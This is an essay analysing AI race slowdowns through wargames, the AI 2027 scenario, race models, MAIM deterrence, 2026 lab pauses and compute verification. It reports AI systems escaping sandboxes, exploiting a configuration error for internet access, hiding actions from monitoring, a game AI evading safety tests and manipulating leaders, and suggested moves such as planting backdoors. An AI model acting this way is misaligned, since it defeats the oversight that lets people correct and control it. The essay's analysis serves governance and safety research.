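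China put all its resources into closing the compute gap and could be ahead of the United States on safety, but it could not get a treaty. Even economic partners such as Brazil would not support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington.

Kwa's explanation rests on each country's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, which is what it can fall back on if there is no deal. The United States has more compute, so it can fall back on winning the race and accepting some risk of AI takeover, while China can fall back only on losing. China therefore gains from almost any pause the United States proposes that leaves it a share of the future, but when it proposes a pause itself, it has little to offer a rival that expects to win and does not care about the risk of takeover.

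Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that the future is worth 100, that the winner of the race gets 90 and the loser 10, and that both get nothing if AI takes over. Suppose also that a pause removes the risk of takeover, and that everyone expects the United States to win. If both governments put the risk at 20%, racing is worth 72 to the United States (80% of 90) and 8 to China, so a pause that divides the future 75 to 25 is better for both. If American leaders see no risk, racing is worth 90 to them, and they will refuse any deal that leaves China more than the 10 they expect it to get by losing. China's own fear of AI makes it willing to accept a smaller share, but doesn't reduce the share the Americans demand.

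The bargain therefore depends on how dangerous American leaders think AI is. China could try to change their minds with evidence, or make racing less attractive by threatening sabotage or war, as its leaders consider doing in AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side in Kwa's game could have been bolder and pressed for a deal sooner. It had little time to try, because the game started only about nine months before superintelligence.

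The two games were not a controlled experiment. The AI player drew its goals from a range that included good ones, bad ones and mixtures, so one AI may have been more dangerous than the other by chance. The first result also depended heavily on the game's premise that the American government already wanted to stop. But the argument about fallbacks doesn't depend on who won, and anyone can check it without playing. The failed talks in AI 2027 follow the same logic, but they aren't independent confirmation because the same group developed both the scenario and the game.

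The "Optimal China" game also suggests what can happen when talks fail. Its AI sought power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the power-seeking because they looked mainly for flagrant misdeeds, which this AI would not have committed. Once the AIs were capable enough, every important leader needed one as an adviser, and the AIs used quarrels between people to advance their own goals. Kwa thought persuasion could make even an obedient AI dangerous if the people it advised rewrote the rules it was supposed to follow. He was not sure real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games.

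One of the AI's goals was to follow its specification, a document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. The players used OpenAI's real specification. The AI gave priority to principles such as human rights, then to its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator writes for it. When a power struggle broke out inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt. An AI that follows instructions may therefore satisfy the condition of checkable AI and still make it easier for someone to rule without limits on their power.

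At one point missiles destroyed data centres containing much of the world's compute. This is close to Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs, but it did not end the contest. Taiwan became more important, because a month's output from its factories was now a larger share of the world's remaining chips. Destroying existing chips gains little time unless somebody also controls the production of new ones.

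### What American officials might advise

RAND's exercises come closest to showing what American officials would recommend in a crisis, which matters if so much depends on how worried Washington is. The players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players respond to two briefings about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The exercises show what people in those roles would want to do and what they would need to know first, but not whether a slowdown would hold, because RAND writes the scenario in advance and nobody plays China or the AI.

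*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reported on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first briefing, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks for government support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an entente with China. Players who thought whoever built AGI first would gain a lasting lead gave more serious consideration to options that would help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. They also favoured acting so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

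The same considerations decide the invented bargain above. A player will race if they think the winner gets 90 and the risk is small, but will look for a deal if they think the winner gets 60 or the risk is large. The players had no quick way to settle either question. They wanted the government to be able to judge companies' technical claims and assess whether a lead in AGI would last. Until it can, American policy may depend on which officials happen to take part in the decision.

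*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which opens after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

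Over four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They did not think the government could do both, because it can hardly mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation. All four groups wished the two governments had already set up a back channel for discussing rogue AI.

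This complicates Critch's hope that startling demonstrations of AI will persuade outsiders to regulate it. A frightening incident could lead two rivals to cooperate, but it could also push them closer to war during the week when nobody can identify the attacker. Whether it leads to a slowdown may depend on how fast investigators can trace it and whether the two governments were already talking.

In every run, some players argued that even with a rogue AI loose, the country would need more AI to defend itself against cyberattacks, and they asked for a plan to keep research going. All the groups also wanted to switch off vulnerable machines, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do so and would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines. A coordinated slowdown would face both problems, because governments would have to turn off systems that some of their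 advisers see as protection.

### How much weight the games can bear

The number of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, and the findings come from a structured discussion among three facilitators about what they remembered. They mention agreements in "a few games" but do not say how many. RAND's two reports cover ten of its 52 runs. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, current and former government officials held 17 of the 50 places, and analysts held the rest. One run had a single official, alongside nine junior analysts and two senior ones.

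Most players also came to the games through networks of people who already thought about AI. Intelligence Rising found its groups by word of mouth, and five of its games took place at conferences of effective altruists, a movement in which many people work on AI risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. This bias makes it more striking that no players held back a dangerous system, since people who worry about AI should be more willing to do so than most executives. But nobody is really harmed in a game, and players who have spent an afternoon building an AI may want to see what it does.

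The people who run the games strongly influence the results. Intelligence Rising's facilitators designed the game, judged the moves and then wrote the study, and they list all of this among its limitations. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes it unsurprising that they usually did so. The AI Futures Project's games follow AI 2027's pace, and the games in turn informed AI 2027, so neither can confirm that progress will be that fast. A player who had tried both a long AI Futures game and a similar 90-minute exercise felt that each was limited by how much time the game master had to improvise rulings on players' more creative ideas.

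Late starting points make cooperation look harder than it may be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and then agreeing on treaties with strong verification. None of this is possible in a game that starts nine months before superintelligence. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because agreements were also rare in Intelligence Rising, which gives players several two-year turns.

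Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. Kwa played under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and he does not disclose his own role or who else took part. The rule helps officials and company researchers speak freely, but it also keeps outsiders from learning whether the person who refused China's offer had ever worked in government, or whether the same few enthusiasts play in every game.

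Players also leave many moves untried. A critic of AI 2027 asked why Agent-4 did not plant a backdoor in OpenBrain's network, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or leak damaging information about the staff who wanted to slow down. One of the scenario's writers answered that none of this had happened in their games, and that the players might have lacked imagination. A human playing a superintelligence will miss options that a real one would find, so the games probably make AIs look easier to contain than they would be. Kokotajlo's complaint about the Chinese team shows that players can underplay a human side too, which makes a failed slowdown look more hopeless than it should.

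An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, distinguishes wargames that teach from wargames that help answer a question. The second kind includes exploratory games about new problems and games meant to be played many times. The designers of Intelligence Rising describe it as mainly a teaching game. RAND's series is exploratory, and Girven describes its purpose as preparedness rather than prediction.

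None of these games can give the probability that a slowdown would succeed. In an AI Futures game, a dice roll determines whether the AI is friendly, so the share of games with a friendly AI mostly reflects the odds the designers chose. Even if Kokotajlo compiled the statistics Harms asked for, they would partly repeat the assumptions behind the game. The same is true of Intelligence Rising, where a dice roll usually determines whether the AI is safe even after a treaty that nobody breaks.

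A game can reveal an incentive that its designers had overlooked. The Intelligence Rising facilitators came to believe that a guarantee of autonomy was critical only after watching one losing side after another attack the winner. Once a game has revealed a reason like this, others can examine the reasoning for themselves, so its value no longer depends on how many people played or who they were.

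Repeated games could also show whether changing one thing makes a difference. To test Kwa's explanation, organisers could run the same game twenty times with a cautious America and twenty times with a cautious China, keeping the AI's goals the same. Smith and colleagues suggest a similar test for RAND's Robot Insurgency, running it again with players who can trace the attack quickly to find out how much that ability would help.

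## How long a leader can slow down, and how well it knows its rival

Harms and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether any real company would have the two-month lead that OpenBrain holds in AI 2027. A company with such a lead could slow down without a treaty, but once the lead ran out, it would have to speed up again or accept second place. How long the lead lasted would depend on how fast both sides were moving, and the leader could only estimate its rival's speed.

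### What a two-month lead buys

For August 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenBrain's progress multiplier at 25x and DeepCent's at 10x, with DeepCent two months behind. The lead is measured in OpenBrain's time, so in August DeepCent is where OpenBrain was in June. Working out how long DeepCent needs to cover the same ground requires converting the lead into ordinary progress, meaning the work on algorithms that researchers would do without AI help.

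OpenBrain was slower in June than in August. If it averaged 20 times the ordinary pace over the two months of its lead, it made 2 × 20 = 40 months of ordinary progress. DeepCent makes ten months of ordinary progress in each calendar month, so it would need 40 ÷ 10 = 4 months to catch up if OpenBrain stopped completely.

OpenBrain could also slow down without stopping. At 5x, its lead would shrink by only five months of ordinary progress per calendar month, and DeepCent would need eight months to catch up. At 10x, DeepCent's own pace, the gap would never close. A leader that knows its rival's pace can therefore slow to that pace without losing any of its lead.

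| Change to the example | Gap in ordinary progress | DeepCent's speed | Time until DeepCent draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 months | 10x | 4 months |
| OpenBrain keeps working at 5x | 40 months | 10x | 8 months |
| The true lead is one month | 20 months | 10x | 2 months |
| The true lead is three months | 60 months | 10x | 6 months |
| DeepCent steals a month-old model | 20 months | 12.5x | 1.6 months |
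| DeepCent speeds up as it does in the story | 40 months | 10x and rising | 2.3 months |
| Cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 25% | 40 months | 7.5x | 5.3 months |

The calculation is heavily simplified. It uses a round 20x as the average multiplier. OpenBrain's multiplier was 4x in March, and smooth growth from there to 25x would give an average of about 18x for the last two months, which shortens the budget to three and a half months. The multiplier also covers only algorithms, while Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to more compute. Even if DeepCent's algorithms were equally good, it would still have half as many chips as OpenBrain.

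The least realistic assumption is that DeepCent stays at 10x. Its AIs improve too, and by February 2028 they give it a multiplier of 150x. If its speed grew smoothly from 10x to 150x, DeepCent would close the gap in a little over two months. A slowdown at this stage shrinks the lead quickly because the rival is accelerating while the leader makes no progress. OpenBrain even loses some of its earlier progress, since it replaces Agent-4 with a weaker model.

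Each month of error in the estimated lead changes the budget by two months. OpenBrain's detour to a trustworthy model takes about three months. A leader that believes it has a four-month budget expects to finish with a month to spare, but if its true lead is one month, it finishes a month behind. Misjudging the rival's speed has a similar effect. If DeepCent were running at 13x, the spare month would almost disappear.

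Theft does more damage because it both shrinks the gap and speeds up the thief. Suppose DeepCent steals a model that is one month old. The gap falls to 20 months of ordinary progress, and DeepCent can use the model for its own research. In the story, DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, so the stolen model might raise its pace to 12.5x. It would then catch up in about seven weeks.

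A pause also makes slow theft more useful. Agent-3 is a file of about ten terabytes, and OpenBrain has closed so many of its fast internet connections that copying the file out would take more than three months. A model stolen that slowly is out of date when it arrives if OpenBrain is still racing, but a four-month pause lets the thief finish copying while the model is still the best in the world.

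Laws that punish harm afterwards do not give a leader more time to slow down. AI Futures Project imagines that Congress made AI developers strictly liable for damage in 2026, and asks how that would help an OpenBrain that distrusts Agent-4 and has a rival two months behind. Liability might have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but OpenBrain would face the same choice about whether to slow down.

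### Spies, stolen weights and data centres

China knows OpenBrain very well at first. In January 2027, about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do. Several people in the project are spies, often because China can threaten their families. In February, China copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. DeepCent can then run and test Agent-2 itself instead of relying on other people's descriptions.

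That knowledge goes out of date quickly. The Americans tighten security and require clearances, leaving one spy, who passes on algorithmic secrets simple enough to explain aloud. In August the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the spy. By then Beijing has learned how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. But at 25x, a month-old report misses more than two years of ordinary progress, and by September OpenBrain makes a year's progress every week.

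Washington can monitor China's data centres. American diplomats think a treaty might be possible partly because major data centres are hard to miss, and China has put more than half its compute at a single site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chips and electricity limit how many experiments DeepCent can run, so outsiders can use them to make a rough estimate of its speed, but can learn much less about its algorithms this way. OpenBrain roughly doubles its speed between August and September by running a better model, and its data centres would look the same in satellite images before and after.

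In October, American officials still believe that DeepCent is two months behind, as it was in August. A lead stays at two months only if the follower moves as fast today as the leader did two months ago, so DeepCent would have to be running at about 25x in October instead of 10x. That is possible, but it is unclear how Washington would know, and the Oversight Committee's vote depends on the figure.

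After losing its last spy, China has to develop its own models and expects to fall further behind. Some of its leaders want to steal weights again, perhaps by sending someone into a data centre. Others want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this urgency to China's fear of losing the race, which would exist even if the spy were still in place.

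Once OpenBrain slows down, Beijing no longer has a spy inside the company to confirm that research has really slowed. It can read in the newspapers that OpenBrain may have lost control of an AI, and it hears the President announce that he is taking safety seriously, but if it suspects a trick, it has little reason to slow down in return. Catching the spy therefore protects Washington's lead but makes it harder for Washington to show that it is using the lead for safety. Inspectors could openly verify the slowdown, but only if both governments let them in.

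### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which knowing a rival's position often makes a race more dangerous, even though a leader who can see a wide gap has room to be careful.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best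 given what the others choose.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* then give these risks of disaster:

- 0% if neither team knows any capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if both teams know both

A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Without any information, neither team in this example expects this tradeoff to be worthwhile. When capabilities are public, the leader can see exactly how close its rival is, and it cuts its precautions until the rival no longer gains by competing. Its safety level is then Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is the enmity between the teams, so a very small lead leaves almost no safety. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, which means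 a 70% chance of disaster.

When enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, two teams face a 78% risk when each knows only its own capability and a 67% risk when each also knows the other's. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows even its own capability, but a company with its own test results cannot choose that. Armstrong and colleagues also warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which is a serious drawback if the teams need an agreement.

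Their result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck. Their measure of "decisiveness" sets how strongly a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.5, a state wins about 73% of the time when decisiveness is 2 and more than 99% of the time when it is 10.

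When the model includes luck, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. They expect high decisiveness where a new technology improves on an old one, and low decisiveness where the winner has to find an idea by luck. The race in AI 2027 is closer to the decisive end, since each model helps to build the next and a few months' lead could settle who controls the future. Publishing the size of a small lead could do harm in such a race.

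Wrong information can also do harm, because a leader who overestimates its rival gives up safety to win a race that it may be running alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as an example. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to delay so that physicists could do more calculations, but uncertainty about Germany's progress weighed in favour of going ahead. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

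Being behind also affects how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but DeepCent behaves the same way when it picks a quick, unproven safety method because it cannot risk losing time. A leader that slows down might relieve that pressure on its rival and come under the same pressure itself.

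A leader could also share some of its technology with a rival in return for the rival leaving the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes work by Stafford and Trager on information-sharing agreements of this kind, inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The leader gains from such a deal if the two sides are not too close in capability. The deal is most attractive while the lead is large, so a leader that first spends two months slowing down has less to offer.

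### A pause that the rival might join

The budget calculation assumes that a rival keeps racing once it catches up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when a firm that cares only about profit would stop racing at that point. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed rate, which is slower than a firm's full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

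Both firms may race forever. In the alternative, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The rival races until the two are level. If they aren't too far ahead of safety at that point, both wait for it to catch up. In that case the leader can use up its whole lead without losing the race, because its rival has the same reason to stop.

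Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, either can last, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year when both firms develop at full speed, that safety advances at half that speed, and that the risk is constant once a firm goes beyond what is safe. Under the formulas, pacing is then more profitable for both firms if the risk of disaster is above 10% a year. This threshold would be lower if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else, and not just their own lost profits.

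In AI 2027, one reason OpenBrain and DeepCent don't pause when they draw level in December 2027 is that OpenBrain has more chips and expects to pull ahead. The model leaves this out because it gives both firms the same top speed. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they wrote the model for companies. They also assume that safety advances just as quickly whether or not anyone pauses, while in AI 2027 it advances because OpenBrain puts its AIs and hundreds of researchers to work on it.

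Secrecy makes pacing harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed period, a firm that breaks the pause can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from cheating. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react afterwards, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. If a rival can see a breach and respond by racing again, both sides have a reason to keep the pause. Knowledge of a rival's progress is therefore more useful to two sides already trying to hold back than to two sides committed to racing.

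### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival could also respond with force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Expecting this, each state would hold back. Several states would then share the power to stop dangerous AI, instead of one actor gaining it through a pivotal act.

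A leader that wants to slow down can gain time by sabotaging its rival. In December 2027, American cyberattacks and DeepCent's precautions against them slow the Chinese project by about 25%, which would turn the four months in the example into more than five. But the rival can also sabotage the leader, and an attack may fail. The first American attack, in February 2027, fails because DeepCent has already disconnected its main site from outside networks.

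Deterrence needs much better intelligence than a slowdown does. A leader that is slowing down only has to know roughly how far behind its rival is. A state that threatens sabotage has to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds and know where to strike. If it strikes too early, it may start a war over a project years from its goal, and if it waits too long, it can no longer stop its rival. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the central objection that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress, which is harder to do reliably than its proponents acknowledge. AI 2027 shows why observation might be so hard. OpenBrain's most important advances are ideas a person could explain in conversation, and its AI research speedup goes from 25x to 50x in about a month.

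MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares MAIM with an earlier proposal, in which countries that had agreed to limit AI would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. That plan assumed there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent AI smarter than humans. MAIM needs the same assumption to hold between two great powers that are hiding their work from each other. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical of MAIM.

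Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and that the right stabilising measures could turn that impulse into a system of deterrence. Losing sides in the Intelligence Rising wargames often attacked the leader, which gives this some support. The reply is a good answer to critics who think the alternative is a world without sabotage. But a state that is ready to strike is more dangerous when it cannot see what its rival is doing, so the argument makes the problem of observation more pressing.

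AI 2027 cites the MAIM proposal when China considers going to war to get a slowdown, but the threat does not deter the US President from racing.

### The pauses of 2026

Real leads are hard to measure even in peacetime. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, one month after OpenAI released o1, which had similar abilities, so China was a month behind by release date. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and had a comparable model some time before the release. An outsider relying on release dates could easily make the one-month error that halves the budget in the example.

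In February 2026 Anthropic made its commitment to pause development conditional on having a lead. This is consistent with the idea that a company's lead determines how long it can slow down. But if every developer adopted the same condition, it would bind only the one in front, and in a close race perhaps nobody. Each company would also be judging its own lead, with incomplete knowledge of its rivals and a commercial interest in concluding that the lead is too small to require a pause.

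OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their work between July and September 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped frontier training and moved resources to safety in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running AI. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

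OpenAI paused training again that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

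Eleven days is less than a tenth of the four months available in the example. If OpenAI's nearest rival worked at its normal speed throughout, it gained eleven days of its own progress, plus whatever time OpenAI lost in restarting. Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) estimates what OpenAI lost by pausing or mentions a rival that stopped at the same time. Other executives had endorsed a slower pace, but endorsing one does not reduce a company's lead.

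The pause shows that a leading developer will briefly stop training when it has a specific fault to repair. It is weaker evidence that one would stop for months while researchers worked out how to align a more capable system, because that work has no obvious finishing point. Even the repairs are hard for outsiders to confirm. In a review earlier in the year, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported.

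OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. A rival that had paused to match it, and relied only on its announcements, would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

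## Verifying that both sides have slowed down

Two governments could not rely on announcements like OpenAI's, because each would suspect the other of declaring a pause and continuing in secret. Each would need a way to verify that the other was keeping the agreement.

Inspectors would have to find out where the chips are, what they are being used for, and whether research that needs few chips is continuing. They could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. For example, they could locate every data centre but miss a forbidden training job running in one of them, or miss research that doesn't need a data centre.

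| Method | Is it ready? | How it can fail | What it can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Companies already keep them | Smuggling, resale through shell companies | Customers and order sizes |
| Factory inspections | Could begin soon | Secret factories, deceived inspectors | Manufacturing techniques |
| Site inspections | Could begin at once | Inspectors don't know where to look | Military and commercial work on the site |
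| Location attestation | Needs development | Stolen keys, chips that stop answering | Positions of sensitive sites |
| Monitoring of declared data centres | Pilots only | Unmonitored cables, false declarations | Model weights, customer data |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Frightened or coached staff | Research ideas |

### Finding the chips

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. The agreement works only if both countries know where almost every AI chip is. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how they would locate the chips. It was posted on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of AI 2027 co-writer Scott Alexander.

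New chips are the easier part to verify because only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments would tell the factories to supply only licensed customers, and each would send auditors to compare what the factories make with what they deliver.

To find chips already in use, investigators would start with the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, trace each batch to its final owner, and then check in person. Most of the chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project estimates this would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

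Some of the paperwork needed for verification already exists. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and to certify the physical security of the sites where their chips end up, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. But smugglers already bring restricted chips into China, and Chinese firms use shell companies to get around export checks. A government that expects an agreement can also set chips aside before counting begins.

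Inspectors can visit a declared site, count the chips and read their serial numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could start immediately but need access to the data centres, which a government may refuse, especially where it does military work.

The alternative in that study is remote location attestation, in which the chip proves where it is. In the usual design, the chip holds a secret key. A server at a known location sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with the key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. An attacker who extracted the key could put it in a decoy near the server and take the real chip elsewhere. Older chips may lack the feature. If a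 chip stops responding, inspectors can't tell whether it is broken or hidden.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can fairly easily check that a known data centre has switched everything off, but most proposals don't require a full shutdown. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), limits the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model but lets people keep using today's AI. Inspectors therefore have to tell permitted work from forbidden work while the chips are running.

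*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to do this, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how the same design protects secrets. It works roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares what its chips are running.
2. Network taps, devices attached to the cables, record the data that passes between the chips.
3. The foreign inspectors receive a signed hash of each record, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone altered it. The operator keeps the data itself.
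4. Later, the inspectors pick some of the records at random, and the operator sends those into a sealed computing facility with no connection to the outside.
5. Machines in the facility rerun the declared computation and compare the results with the records.
6. Only an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand leaves the facility.

Each country relies on its own equipment to protect its own interests, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The only parts both must trust are simple analogue components that they can inspect.

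Random sampling reduces the number of records inspectors have to check. If 1% of an operator's records are false, 500 random checks will find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If only 0.1% are false, 500 checks will miss them all about 61% of the time, and inspectors would need about 5,000 to be as sure of finding one. A cheat who needs only a little computing is therefore much harder to catch than one who needs a lot.

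A tap also can't detect traffic on a cable that the inspectors don't know about. The design can add other checks, such as measuring how much power the chips draw or testing whether their memory contains what the operator declared, which leaves less room for a second, secret program. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that verification would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

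Nobody has yet used such a system to check a rival state. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved engineering problems. A tap on an optical cable diverts some of the light, and the remaining signal may be too weak without amplification. Manufacturers would also have to make enough taps that can keep up with the traffic inside an AI data centre. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration on chips that only run finished models, since training involves far more communication between chips.

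Some pilots have begun. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a testbed in which a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment and publishes its findings, including failures. Both companies stand to gain if the field succeeds, and Amodo's account includes no results. Monitoring one rack is also much easier than monitoring a hostile country's largest data centre.

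The equipment could itself become a target. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop where about 40 specialists discussed how to move confidential data into a sealed facility without giving foreign hackers a new way in. They also found that verification can conflict with security, because a data centre that can resist the best state hackers may have to encrypt its internal traffic, which a tap cannot read unless someone designs a workaround.

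A rule against training may also stop less research than it seems to. OpenBrain's copies of Agent-4 do their research by running, so an inspector who checked only for training would miss it. Inspectors would need to know which model the chips run and what it is working on. The designs allow for this in principle by permitting only approved models and excluding some uses. But it is much harder to judge whether a million pages of AI reasoning contain forbidden research than to check that a data centre is running the approved model.

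### Research without many chips

MIRI's draft would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training powerful models on scattered home computers. But a ban on research is hard to check because people can develop ideas without a factory or equipment that gives off detectable heat.

Inspectors would have to question people about their work. They could keep a register of researchers who had worked on advanced AI, interview them about their current jobs, and compare their answers. If thirty specialists in one city could not explain where they worked, inspectors would have a reason to look for a secret laboratory. Whistleblowers could report a laboratory directly if another country offered them protection. Governments already know how to do this kind of work, and it needs no new hardware.

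Interviewing researchers works only if they dare to speak, and a government could silence them by threatening their families. Interviews also put legitimate secrets at risk. A foreign interviewer could learn the kind of ideas that China's last spy passes on in AI 2027 just by asking a researcher what she did last month.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls for faster development of lie detectors and of AI auditors that could examine secret material and report only whether it breaks the rules. In the scenario, such tools eventually convince both governments that no covert project exists, but neither tool is reliable enough for that today.

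How much this matters depends on how far research can go without large experiments, and the AI Futures Project admits it does not know. If small experiments are nearly as useful as big ones, regulating big data centres will not slow algorithmic progress much, and governments might have to limit the total number of chips instead.

### Why the talks fail in AI 2027

An appendix to AI 2027 arranges verification methods by how much trust and new technology they require. Two governments that trust each other a little could declare where their chips are and let inspectors confirm it. Governments that didn't trust each other at all would want to track the whole supply chain and build location tracking into every chip. To stop research while existing AIs keep running, governments could remove the fast connections between chips, which matter more for research than for everyday use. The appendix warns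 that the methods that require the least trust might not be ready before AI progress accelerates.

The scenario treats the failure of the December 2027 talks as political, because neither government believes the mechanisms would prove the other honest. The failure is more technical than that suggests, because a government that has never seen the equipment detect cheating has good reason to doubt it. Only testing can remove that doubt, and testing takes time. Amodo cites a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites before their governments relied on the method.

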